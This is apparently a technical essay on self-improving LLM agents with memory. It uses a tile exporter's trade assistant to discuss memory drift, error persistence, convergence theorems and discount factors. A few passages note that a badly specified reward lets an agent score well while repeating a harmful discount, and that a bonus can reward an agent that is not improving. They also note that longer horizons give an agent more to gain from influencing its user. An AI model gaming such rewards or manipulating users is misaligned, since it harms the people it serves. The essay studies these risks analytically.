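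The fourth session starts with a false rule and one apparent exception to it. The Munich order now counts as evidence for the rule, although the assistant gave that discount only because of the note. Since f_u normally returns its input unchanged, it preserves this error as reliably as it preserves the fact about euros. Automatic pruning of long-term memory might have removed the error, but the version of EvoAgent that Zhang and colleagues tested did not have it.

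The change from "gives" to "standard" is an example of what *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls memory drift, in which stored knowledge gradually departs from the truth. In the paper's example, a mild preference grows stronger each time a model rewrites it, until the agent acts against what the user wants.

### How often models invent facts, and how long the errors last

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how often models invent facts about users. The researchers gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. A separate model, acting as judge, classified 143,616 claims in the answers and found that between 35% and 49% of each model's claims went beyond the evidence. The tasks explain much of this, because describing someone's home from three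 facts requires invention. When the researchers asked the same models to list what they could infer and link each item to evidence, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. A reviewer that has to cite the exporter's words for every note would therefore probably make far fewer mistakes than one that writes freely.

Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which each model kept a profile over eight rounds of conversation. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their inferences from one round to the next. At a constant 5%, half the inferences would remain after about 14 rounds, and at 0.4%, after about 170. These rates may be too low for other systems, because the pilot covered only two fictional people and the models had instructions to retain earlier entries. No model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. For example,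 GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for the first time for fun.

The exporter's correction in the third session changed a draft and left the rule in memory. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference this makes. The researchers planted one false statement in the third turn of 15-turn dialogues and followed it through the remaining 12, using two models with about seven billion weights each. With one, Qwen2.5-7B, the error raised the share of replies containing it by 58 percentage points in the next turn, but by only 4 points twelve turns later. The error lasted longer in memory, and direct questions could still elicit it after it had disappeared from ordinary replies.

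In another test with Qwen, the researchers made one repair shortly after planting the error. Restoring only the dialogue removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, restoring only the memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. For the exporter, this suggests that deleting the line about German buyers would help more than correcting the Cologne quotation, and that doing both would be best.

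The write rule affected how long the error lasted. The error gradually faded when the model rewrote its memory after every turn, but stayed when the memory stored each exchange as a separate entry. So rewriting can remove mistakes that appending preserves, though it may remove correct information too.

### Errors that spread to new records

In the exporter's second session, an old error produced a new one. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this effect in three agents, each run mostly on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networked devices. Each retrieves similar past tasks from memory and uses them as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output,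 whether good or bad.

The researchers started each agent with 100 or 180 records and compared four rules for adding more. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| Rule for adding records | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what an LLM judge accepts | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
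| Add what matches the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents performed worse when they added every record to memory than when they added none, even though EHRAgent ended with 2,411 records instead of 100. To test whether errors in the records were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved tasks but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. For the agents that had added everything or relied on the LLM judge, the gap between the two versions widened with more tasks, as one would expect if each error led to further errors.

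Deleting records helped only when the agent's results were scored well. One rule removed a record if the agent had used it several times with poor average results. The CIC-IoT agent improved from 63.3% to 67.7% when the researchers scored those results against the correct answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when an LLM judge scored them. For the tile exporter, the closest thing to a correct answer is the exporter's own check of each draft, and that check failed in the second session.

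### Notes that get worse with rewriting

A model can also damage a memory that contains no errors. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports a case from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, in which an agent rewrote all its notes after every task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. The researchers call this context collapse. This is a single case, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

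ACE stores the agent's notes as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. The LLM drafts only new or changed items, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so a bad edit may spoil one item but won't erase the rest.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines slower damage, which builds up as a model repeatedly updates its memory. The researchers took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory and gave it the correct solutions to turn into general lessons. When the model wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated them after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 after ten rounds. The drop from 100% somewhat overstates the damage, because the researchers had selected only puzzles the model had already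 solved. In a fairer repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the update at a time. These are GPT-5.4's accuracies after 400 steps in a larger stream of such puzzles:

| How the agent updates its notes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
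| Adds and deletes lessons, but never edits them | 64.0 |
| Only adds lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keeps the original solutions and writes no lessons | 76.6 |

The model did worse when it edited old lessons or saw them while writing new ones, presumably because it built on its own earlier mistakes. Even the best way of writing lessons was worse than keeping the solutions. One fault that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in the lessons is that the model drops the condition under which a rule applies. The exporter's discount note has this fault, because it leaves out the discontinued colour.

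Stronger models had the same problem. Given full control of its own memory, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, keeping part of its gain. Storing memory as separate items, as ACE does, did not fully prevent the problem either. With two of four models on AppWorld, ACE beat every variant that kept the raw records, though with one of those two it did so only when it had access to the correct answers. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it beat them all with none of the three models tested.

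These results seem to conflict with those of Xiong and colleagues, whose agents got worse when they kept everything. The results probably differ because Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose experiences that were useful from the start, while Xiong's agents also stored their own failures. Raw records work well as memory if somebody has checked them, but a model that keeps rewriting its notes can lose useful information even from correct ones.

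Several papers therefore recommend keeping the original record alongside the note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, advises that a general lesson keep links to its evidence and not replace that evidence by default. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes a log of past episodes that the agent cannot change. The software periodically corrects the working memory against this log. With such a log, the reviewer in the second session could have looked up the Hamburg order and found the discontinued colour.

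Raw records take up space, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that an agent can't keep them all in use forever. A shorter option is to put the reason in the note, as in "5% off for Hamburg buyer: last pallets of a discontinued colour (session 1)". At 75 characters each, 29 such notes would fit in Hermes Agent's 2,200-character memory file.

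## What the agent chooses, and what has been proved about it

Solving an MDP means finding the best policy, but when an agent's weights never change, it isn't obvious which part of the software to count as the policy. It could be the rule that picks a memory, the text of a skill, or the model's decisions about what to write down. The definition of the policy differs even between papers that use almost the same tuple, so a theorem about one system may not apply to another.

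### The composite policy

In Memento, Zhou and colleagues combine the retrieval policy μ, which picks a case c from the memory M, with the LLM's response to that case. The result is a composite policy:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p_LLM(a | s, c)

Suppose the trade assistant has stored two cases, one recording that German buyers get their prices in euros and one about packaging. As before, the LLM quotes in euros with probability 0.95 if it is given the euro case and 0.4 if it isn't. If μ picks the euro case with probability 0.8, the composite policy quotes in euros with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the chance of an order is 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.2 ≈ 0.45. Perfect retrieval would raise that only to 0.485, because the LLM would still quote in dollars one time in twenty. Only a more clearly written case or a better model would change that.

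Memento learns μ and leaves the LLM alone. For this it needs a value Q(s, M, c), the expected return if the agent retrieves case c now and follows its policy afterwards. The objective also includes a bonus, weighted by α, for spreading retrieval over several cases. The best retrieval policy is then a softmax, a formula that turns values into probabilities:

μ*(c | s, M) = exp(Q*(s, M, c)/α) / Σ_c′ exp(Q*(s, M, c′)/α)

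If only the next order counts, the two Q values in the example are 0.485 and 0.32. The agent picks the euro case with probability 0.84 when α = 0.1, and 0.54 when α = 1. Memento has to estimate Q from experience, so it averages the results of earlier retrievals of the same case, giving more weight to those from similar situations. In practice, it reduces the problem to a single step.

Wang adds a prior μ₀, which favours cases whose situations resemble the current one:

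μ(c | x) ∝ μ₀(c | x) · exp(Q(x, c)/α)

If the packaging case looks more similar and has a prior of 0.7, the probability of picking the euro case at α = 0.1 falls from 0.84 to 0.69. Wang also includes a "void case", which lets the agent retrieve nothing and rely on the LLM's existing knowledge.

### Where the agent ends

Zhou and colleagues count the LLM as part of the agent. In Wang's model it belongs to the environment, so the reward for retrieving a case is an average over what the LLM might do:

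R_LLM(x, c) = Σₐ p_LLM(a | s, c) · R(s, a)

For the euro case this comes to 0.485, as before. Whether the agent is optimal depends on where its boundary is drawn. In Wang's model, an agent that always retrieves the euro case is optimal, since no other retrieval does better with this LLM. If the LLM were part of the agent and could be changed, the best policy would always quote in euros and win the order with probability 0.5.

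The boundary also determines whether a bad note can be attributed to the policy. In Wang's model, the software stores each result automatically as part of the transition, so no policy chooses which results to keep. Zhang and colleagues list profile updates, memory updates and skill proposals among EvoAgent's actions, so in their model the false note about German discounts is attributed to the policy.

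EvoAgent has no procedure that learns to choose better actions. It follows a fixed sequence of steps to select a skill. The software picks the first skill whose trigger word appears in the user's message. If there is none, it compares the message numerically with the skill descriptions and accepts the closest match above a threshold (0.75 in the paper's experiments). If no match is close enough, it prompts the LLM to choose. The weights, the review prompts and the update logic are also fixed.

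EvoAgent's policy, as a function of its full four-part state, is therefore the same in the hundredth session as in the first. Only the files, which are an input to that function, have changed. If "policy" instead means what the agent does in a given task situation, then the policy can be said to have changed, and Gao and colleagues' condition for self-evolution makes sense here when read this way. Zhang and colleagues describe their system as a bounded form of self-improvement. They do not claim recursive self-improvement, because the procedure that produces the improvements never improves.

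### Learning the skills

A system can also keep its retrieval rule fixed and try to improve what there is to retrieve. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Pro*, define a Skill-MDP, (S, A, Ω, P, R, γ), in which Ω is the pool of skills. Their policy has the same two factors as Memento's:

π_Ω(ω, a | s) = μ(ω | s, Ω) · π_LLM(a | s, ω)

Here ω is the selected skill. Both μ and the LLM stay fixed, and an update procedure rewrites Ω after each batch of tasks. The formal objective is to find the update procedure whose final pool gives the highest return.

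Each skill has an activation condition, a procedure and a termination condition, all written in plain language. This is the structure of an option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999 to let a reinforcement learning agent choose courses of action that last several steps. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy the agent follows while the option runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. Choosing among options turns an MDP into a semi-Markov decision process, where one choice may take any number of steps. If preparing a quotation takes six steps at γ = 0.9, the value of the state that follows is multiplied by 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

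Written skills differ from options because an option's policy gives exact action probabilities, whereas a skill's effect depends on the LLM that reads it. The current skill also has to be part of the state, because it determines the next action until it terminates. EvoAgent's skills have triggers and instructions but no termination condition, so they fit the definition of an option less closely.

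Mi and colleagues improve a skill by having an LLM read several attempts that used it, suggest changes and draft new versions. They then score each draft on the recorded attempts, using a test modelled on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each policy change. For each recorded action, the test divides the probability that the LLM would take that action with the new text by the probability with the old text. It limits this ratio to a narrow range around 1 and multiplies it by the action's advantage, which measures how much better than average the results were after that action.

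Suppose the assistant quoted in euros and the advantage was 0.5. The old skill gives that action a probability of 0.4 and the draft gives it 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. If the limit on the ratio is 1.2, the action contributes 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The draft's score is the average contribution over all recorded actions, and the best draft enters the pool if its score is above zero.

Mi and colleagues take a positive score to mean that the draft should outperform the old skill. But an unchanged skill has a ratio of 1 everywhere, so its score is the average advantage in the batch, and zero is the right threshold only if that average is zero. The score also can't reflect the benefit of a useful action that the agent never tried with the old text.

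Even so, testing the drafts seems to help. On Mastermind, a code-guessing game, the agent's average return was 0.388 without skills, 0.482 with the initial skills and 0.606 after the full procedure. When every draft was admitted without testing, the return was 0.453. The results vary widely (the standard deviation for the full procedure was 0.234), so the small difference between 0.453 and the 0.482 for the initial skills may be noise.

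Other systems change both factors. *Memento-Skills* trains its router to predict which skill will succeed and also rewrites the skills. It scored 13.7 percentage points higher than a version that never rewrote them on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 20.8 points higher on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam. *Experience Makes Skillful* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Memento's tuple for a medical agent, SkeMex, whose skills each have a utility score. The score rises when the agent uses the skill in cases that go better than average for their clinical category, and it falls when the skill does harm. The software uses the scores to retrieve skills and to decide which to keep. It retrieves skills only once per task, at the start, whereas Memento's formula includes a choice at every step.

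| System | What it tries to improve | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Memento, Memento 2 | Retrieval policy | LLM; rule for storing cases |
| Memento-Skills | Skill router and skill files | LLM |
| SkeMex | Utility scores and skill files | LLM |
| Skill-Pro | Skill files | LLM; selection rule |
| EvoAgent | Profile, memory and skills, with no computed objective | LLM; skill matching; review procedure |

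### Steps within a task and updates between tasks

Skill-Pro's objective covers two processes that run at different speeds: an inner one, in which the agent takes steps within a task, and an outer one, in which it updates its files between tasks. For the trade assistant, a session contains 50 inner steps and ends with at most one review.

In Gao and colleagues' survey, the inner process is a POMDP and the outer one is an update operator f:

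f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

Π is the whole agent system, including its models, prompts, memory and tools. τ is the record of the last task, r is the feedback on it, and Π′ is the agent that starts the next task. The objective is to choose the f that gives the highest total utility over a sequence of tasks. This differs from choosing good actions, because an assistant could handle today's quotation well and still save a note that makes next week's worse.

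The designers of each system in the table choose its update procedure f, and no system searches for the best f while in use. Learning f from a single user's experience would be slow, because an exporter who holds three sessions a week produces only 156 outer steps in a year, compared with about 7,800 inner steps.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, built an environment for measuring the outer process. They describe the agent at outer step t as a snapshot, Aₜ = (model, Hₜ), where the model is fixed and Hₜ is everything the agent can rewrite. After a batch of tasks Bₜ, the update rule U produces the next version from the records of the attempts, 𝒯ₜ, and the feedback, Fₜ:

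Hₜ₊₁ = U(Hₜ, Bₜ, 𝒯ₜ, Fₜ)

As the agent learns, the environment saves snapshots and tests them, with updates switched off, on tasks the agent has not learned from. This distinguishes an improvement in the files from a run of easy tasks, which a success rate over time can't do.

In the main experiment, three update methods each made five passes over 80 training tasks in batches of 20. Only AHE, which can edit the agent's tools and control software as well as its prompts, improved on all three sets of evaluation tasks: the validation tasks, new tasks from the same sources, and new tasks from other subjects. ACE, which keeps notes as separate items, made modest gains on both sets of new tasks. Zheng and colleagues also found that an agent could perform well partway through training and then collapse. In a deployed agent, nobody would notice such a collapse without saving and testing old versions.

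### Convergence with a fixed memory

The theorems in Wang's *Memento 2* also separate fast changes from slow ones, allowing the retrieval policy to adapt quickly while the memory files stay fixed or change slowly.

Theorem 8 concerns a procedure that alternates between two steps. The agent computes the value of retrieving each case under its current retrieval policy, then applies the softmax rule to those values to get a better policy. If rewards are bounded, γ is below 1 and the memory stays fixed during each evaluation, the procedure converges to the retrieval policy that maximizes an objective combining reward with a penalty for departing from the prior μ₀.

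The proof relies on the update being a contraction. When the same equation updates any two estimates of the values, the largest difference between them shrinks to at most γ times its former size, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. After 50 updates, at most about 0.5% of the initial difference remains when γ = 0.9, but up to about 60% can remain when γ = 0.99.

Bounded rewards and γ < 1 are easy to arrange. A fixed memory is harder, because a self-improving agent writes to its memory while it works. Wang notes that one can instead treat M as part of the state, which satisfies the condition by definition. But the agent then can't learn the values by trying the same choice many times, because a state that includes an append-only memory never repeats. The exporter could freeze the files for a month while the assistant learned which ones to retrieve, but the assistant couldn't add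 notes during that month.

The theorem also doesn't establish that the contents of memory are good. *Memento-Skills* cites it as a convergence guarantee for a system that rewrites its skills. But the theorem shows only that one can find the best way of choosing from any fixed library, not that the next rewrite will produce a better library. It also doesn't cover how the paper trains its router, which is by a single round of offline learning on LLM-generated requests.

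### Convergence with a slowly changing memory

Theorem 10 allows the memory to change. The agent adjusts its values and retrieval policy with step size ηₜ, and stores a new case with probability ρₜ. Both must shrink over time, with ρₜ shrinking fast enough that ρₜ/ηₜ tends to zero. The memory then changes so slowly compared with the retrieval policy that it is almost fixed. Wang also assumes that the memory stays bounded and that its contents settle down.

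The schedule ηₜ = 1/t^0.6 and ρₜ = 1/t meets the conditions on the step sizes. With it, the trade assistant would store about seven cases in its first 20 sessions and another seven in the next 19,980. Other schedules allow more writes, but the probability of a write still has to fall towards zero. Memento itself stores a case at every step. The conditions also require the ρₜ to add up to infinity, so writing never stops completely, and the agent has to discard old cases to keep the memory bounded.

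An assistant with a small, capped file satisfies the bound, but the file's contents may never settle, because exporters enter new markets and customs rules change. Rewriting can also keep altering a memory when the underlying experience stays the same. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a good set of notes for simulated household tasks, then had a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, keep updating them from the same records. Three other models that used the notes became less successful, sometimes abruptly. The use of a smaller model may partly explain the decline, but GPT-5.5 also became less successful when it managed its own memory.

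If the memory settles, the retrieval policy converges to the best one for that final memory. The tile exporter's final memory could contain the false discount rule. A good retrieval policy might learn to avoid this note, or choose the void case, provided the reward reflects the lost €480. If the reward counts only orders won, a policy that keeps giving discounts could score very well.

### Near-optimal behaviour as memory grows

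Corollary 15 is a stronger claim than the convergence theorems. According to the corollary, the gap between the agent and π*, the best policy for the task itself, disappears as memory covers the space of possible situations.

The proof needs a distance between situations, such as a numerical measure of how similar two texts are. The coverage radius r_M is the distance from the worst-covered situation to its nearest stored case. Wang's crucial assumption is "LLM local consistency". For every situation s and every case c whose situation lies within distance r of s,

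TV(p_LLM(· | s, c), π*(· | s)) ≤ ε_LLM(r), where ε_LLM(r) → 0 as r → 0

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. So the assumption is that an LLM shown a sufficiently similar case acts almost optimally.

This assumes most of the conclusion. The distance compares only situations, so the assumption also covers cases that record bad actions. Suppose the memory contains two cases for the same enquiry from Munich, one with a needless 5% discount and one without. The assumption requires the LLM to respond almost optimally whichever case it is given. The agents that Xiong and colleagues studied tended to copy the stored mistakes instead.

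With this assumption, the agent doesn't need to learn from reward. The corollary uses a simple rule that retrieves the nearest case, and its error term δ_M counts any retrieval of a more distant case as a mistake. The learned policy in Theorems 8 and 10 may deliberately retrieve a more distant case with a higher value, so the corollary doesn't show that this policy becomes optimal. It would be more plausible to assume only that some nearby case leads the LLM to a good action. Learning which case to retrieve would then be useful, but the proof would have to show that the learned policy finds such a case.

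Coverage is also a difficulty because, in *Memento-Skills*, the coverage radius for n cases shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many cases. At the same rate of storage, an assistant that has stored 1,000 cases in 20 sessions would need about 20,500 sessions in total to halve its radius. Wang acknowledges that a large memory may require a lot of computation and that the theory does not fully address the quality of the similarity measure. The policy π* depends only on s, so the result does not cover facts missing from s, such as an exporter's need for cash.

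The radius must shrink to zero, which also conflicts with the bounded memory of Theorem 10 unless that memory can store a case for every situation. If it can't, the radius can at best be small and the guarantee approximate.

More memory doesn't always help in practice either. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave an agent procedures that an LLM had distilled from past attempts. Its success rate was 0.64 with procedures from 8 examples but only 0.20 from 128, the same as with no memory. The success rate held up much better with raw records as their number grew, which gives some support to Wang's choice to store cases unedited.

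### How much the bound guarantees

Wang turns the policy error into a bound on lost value. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance between the agent's policy and π* in any situation, and let Rmax be the largest possible size of a reward. Then the gap in value is at most

2Rmax/(1 − γ)² × Δ

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the future consequences of a single wrong decision. The other appears because the agent can make a wrong decision at every step.

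If every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, every value lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so the values of any two policies differ by at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ). Wang's bound is lower than this trivial bound only if the policy error Δ is below 1 − γ. Δ must therefore be under 10% at γ = 0.9, under 2% at γ = 0.98 (a horizon of one 50-step session), and under 1% at γ = 0.99.

The assistant that always retrieves the euro note quotes in dollars 5% of the time, so its error is 0.05. Suppose that every step is a German quotation, an order earns a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99. The best policy then has value 0.5/0.01 = 50 and the assistant's policy has value 0.485/0.01 = 48.5, a loss of 1.5. Wang's bound on the loss is 1,000, which is weaker than the trivial bound of 200, so the theorem can't show that the assistant performs well here.

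The problem is worse because Memento's actions are strings of text, so two emails that differ by one word are different actions. If π* always sends one wording and the LLM always sends a harmless paraphrase, the total variation distance between them is 1. To make the bound useful, one would have to treat all texts with the same effect as a single action.

All these results assume a reward function. The learning procedure in Theorem 10 and Zhou and colleagues' algorithm must also observe a reward after every action. The trade assistant usually receives no such reward. When it sends a quotation, the tool may report only that the email was sent. The buyer may reply weeks later or not at all, and even an order doesn't show what each of the 50 steps contributed. Until someone supplies a value for rₜ, the assistant can't calculate the Q values its retrieval policy depends on.

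## What discounted return means across sessions

Even if somebody supplied a reward after every step, the assistant would need a rule for weighing today's rewards against those of later sessions. The discount factor γ provides this rule in an MDP. It matters a great deal for a self-improving agent because a write rarely helps the session in which the agent makes it. Saving the note about euros takes a step on Monday and helps with later quotations.

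### An objective that the software never computes

Zhang and colleagues state EvoAgent's objective as the expected discounted reward up to a horizon T. With Rₜ for the reward at step t, the policy should maximise

E[ γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γᵀR_T ]

The definition requires γ to be at least 0 and below 1, and does not specify T. Zhang and colleagues state that the running software does not compute this sum. They rely instead on what they call implicit optimization, in which the software updates the profile and memory and reviews finished sessions. They expect a fuller picture of the user to make later answers more relevant, but they did not measure whether it does. Their experiments use a fixed set of test queries and don't follow performance as the files accumulate.

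The software runs fine without computing γ, but the objective is also the paper's definition of improvement, and that definition is vague until γ, T and the unit of time are fixed. In EvoAgent's transition rule, t counts single steps, while the paper's stated aim is for the assistant to become more effective with continued use, which means across sessions. If T is 50, the sum ends with the first session, and anything the assistant learns about the exporter has no value after that under this objective.

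### A question that costs 1 and returns 0.2

Suppose the assistant could ask the exporter which delivery terms to quote by default. The interruption reduces the reward by 1 now. The answer adds 0.2 to the reward in every later session, because the exporter has one fewer correction to make. Each benefit comes at the same point in its session as the question did.

With γ = 0.99 per step, a delay of one 50-step session multiplies a reward by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. The answer is then worth

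0.2 × (0.605 + 0.605² + 0.605³ + …) = 0.2 × 0.605 / 0.395 ≈ 0.31

This is less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so the assistant should not ask. If γ is 0.99 per session, the answer is worth 0.2 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 19.8, so the assistant should ask. The answer's value equals the penalty when γ is 5/6 per session, or about 0.9964 per step.

If one reads γ as the probability that the exporter comes back, the sum in brackets is the expected number of later sessions:

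| γ per step | γ per session | Expected later sessions | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.9964 | 0.833 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9998 | 0.99 | 99 | 19.8 |

With a γ of 0.99 per step, later rewards keep much of their weight within a 50-step task. But for an exporter who holds three sessions a week, this γ is equivalent to expecting the relationship to end in about half a week. The bottom row corresponds to about eight months, which is much closer to how long people use such a product.

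EvoAgent always asks profile questions in the first conversation. This rule makes sense only with a long horizon, so it amounts to choosing a high γ without stating one.

A high γ per step has drawbacks for anyone who wants to compute the return. At γ = 0.9998, Wang's bound on lost value improves on the trivial bound only if the policy error is below 0.02%. Learning is also slower, taking about 26,000 updates to guarantee the reduction in error that 50 updates guarantee at γ = 0.9. A short horizon also leaves the agent less to gain from influencing its user.

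### How Memento reduces the future to one step

Zhou and colleagues include γ in their definition of a memory-based MDP, and it also appears in their rule for learning the value Q of retrieving a case. After the agent retrieves case c, receives reward r and reaches a new situation, it moves its estimate of Q towards the target

r + γ × (a smoothed maximum of Q over the cases available in the new situation)

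Through the part after the plus sign, a case can earn credit for rewards that arrive several steps later.

The implementation drops that part. One LLM plans and another carries out the plan with tools, and Memento retrieves cases only for the planner. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat each planning decision as a complete problem with a single step, which leaves r as the whole target. In their research tasks r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so they train Q with the usual loss for yes-or-no classification:

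−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

Q(s, c) now estimates the probability that the task succeeds if the planner sees case c. Suppose the trade assistant retrieved the euro case for 200 enquiries of the same kind, and 97 of them led to orders. The average loss is lowest at Q = 97/200 = 0.485, which is the value this case had earlier, when only the next order counted.

Classification is easier to train because the targets are recorded outcomes, which don't shift when the estimates change. It also suits Memento's benchmarks, whose questions are mostly unrelated. Memento stores cases automatically, so it makes no decisions that mainly affect later tasks.

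The trade assistant does face such decisions. With a one-step target, the question about delivery terms is worth −1 however long the exporter stays. The same would be true of checking a doubtful note or rewriting a clumsy skill, if the work lowers today's reward and the benefit comes next week.

*Memento-Skills* also treats routing as a one-step problem, with a horizon of 1. The state is a request, the action is a skill, and the reward shows whether that skill was the right one. The router is a text-matching model. After training, its first choice was suitable in 58% of tasks, up from 53%, and the agent solved 80% of tasks, up from 79%.

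The paper's theory still uses γ and Wang's bound, with its factor of 1/(1 − γ)². For the one-step router, γ is effectively 0, so the bound becomes 2Rmax × Δ, which is never weaker than the trivial bound. Wang's bound is therefore more informative here than for the trade assistant, but it applies only to the next choice of skill.

### Separate discounts for steps and sessions

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one discount factor within an episode and another between episodes. Its system, LaMer, applies meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. LaMer changes the model's weights, so it is a training method and not a self-improving agent in the sense used here.

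In LaMer, the agent has up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting position. After a failed attempt it writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the software adds the reflection and the record of the attempt to the next prompt. The return from step t of episode n is

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + γ_traj · g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + γ_traj² · g₀⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …

Here g is the ordinary discounted return within one episode, computed with discount factor γ_step. The next episode's return is multiplied by γ_traj, regardless of how many steps remain in the current episode.

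Jiang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B with LaMer and with several ordinary reinforcement learning methods, using equal numbers of attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with LaMer and with the strongest of those methods on two puzzle games and a simulated shop.

| | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, ordinary method | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
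| First attempt, LaMer | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| Within three attempts, ordinary method | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Within three attempts, LaMer | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse at first and much better by the third attempt. The question about delivery terms involves the same trade-off, in which the assistant gives something up now for information it can use later.

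LaMer also trains the reflections on the reward of the next episode. A note in a memory file should likewise get credit for what happens when the agent later reads it.

The best γ_traj was about 0.6 on Sokoban and WebShop and about 0.9 on MineSweeper. The higher value for MineSweeper may be partly because the game hides most of the board, which makes early exploration more valuable. Hidden information can't be the whole explanation, because WebShop hides information too. A designer probably has to find the best γ_traj by trial for each kind of task.

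A separate discount factor for sessions isn't enough to make the assistant ask its question. LaMer's default of 0.6 per episode is almost the same as 0.99 per step compounded over 50 steps, and makes the answer worth only 0.30. If the sum stops after three episodes, as it does in LaMer, the answer is worth 0.19. Unlike LaMer's episodes, each of the exporter's sessions brings a new job, and an order lost on Monday stays lost on Tuesday.

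Using two discount factors can also make an agent reverse its preference for no good reason. Suppose both are 0.99. At the first step of a 50-step session, an order at the last step has a weight of 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61, while an order at the first step of the next session has a weight of 0.99, so the agent prefers the later order. At the last step, the weights are 1 and 0.99, so it prefers the earlier one. Setting γ_step to 1 and discounting only between sessions removes the reversal.

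Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, also train an agent to improve across episodes, but discount only within each one. Improvement enters through a bonus added to the reward:

bonus = max(φ − Φ, 0)

φ is the share of subtasks that the agent, looking back, judges it has completed. Φ is the highest average success rate it has reached so far on that task. If Φ is 0.5 and an attempt reaches φ = 0.7, the bonus is 0.2.

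In the trade assistant, such a bonus would go to later sessions that went better than before, not to the question that improved them. The bonus can also reward an agent that isn't improving, because Φ rises only when the agent completes more tasks. An agent that repeatedly reaches 0.7 without completing more tasks receives a bonus of 0.2 every time. RetroAgent outperformed earlier methods, including meta-reinforcement learning, but it also has a memory of written lessons, so its results don't show which treatment of time is better.

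### Average reward

A designer can also drop γ and maximise the average reward per session. Asking about delivery terms raises the average by 0.2, and the penalty of 1 shrinks towards zero as it is spread over more sessions. But a penalty of 1,000 would also shrink towards zero, and asking today would be no better than asking in a year.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a comparison that avoids both problems. One policy is at least as good as another if its expected total reward is at least as high from some point onwards. After n later sessions, the expected total reward from asking is 0.2n − 1 higher than from not asking, so asking is ahead from the sixth session on. A question that reduces reward by 1,000 needs more than 5,000 later sessions to come out ahead. Asking today also stays ahead of asking in a year.

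Both criteria assume that the exporter never leaves. If the exporter stops using the product after three more sessions, asking the question results in a loss of 0.4. An estimate of how long users stay is therefore necessary, and a per-session discount factor is a simple way to include it.

### Keeping only changes that speed up reward

Schmidhuber's *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* describes an agent that modifies its own policy and can undo any of its changes. It undoes a change if reward per unit of time has not increased since the change was made. Unlike the Gödel machine, the agent needs no proof before a rewrite, because it uses the rewards that follow to evaluate the change.

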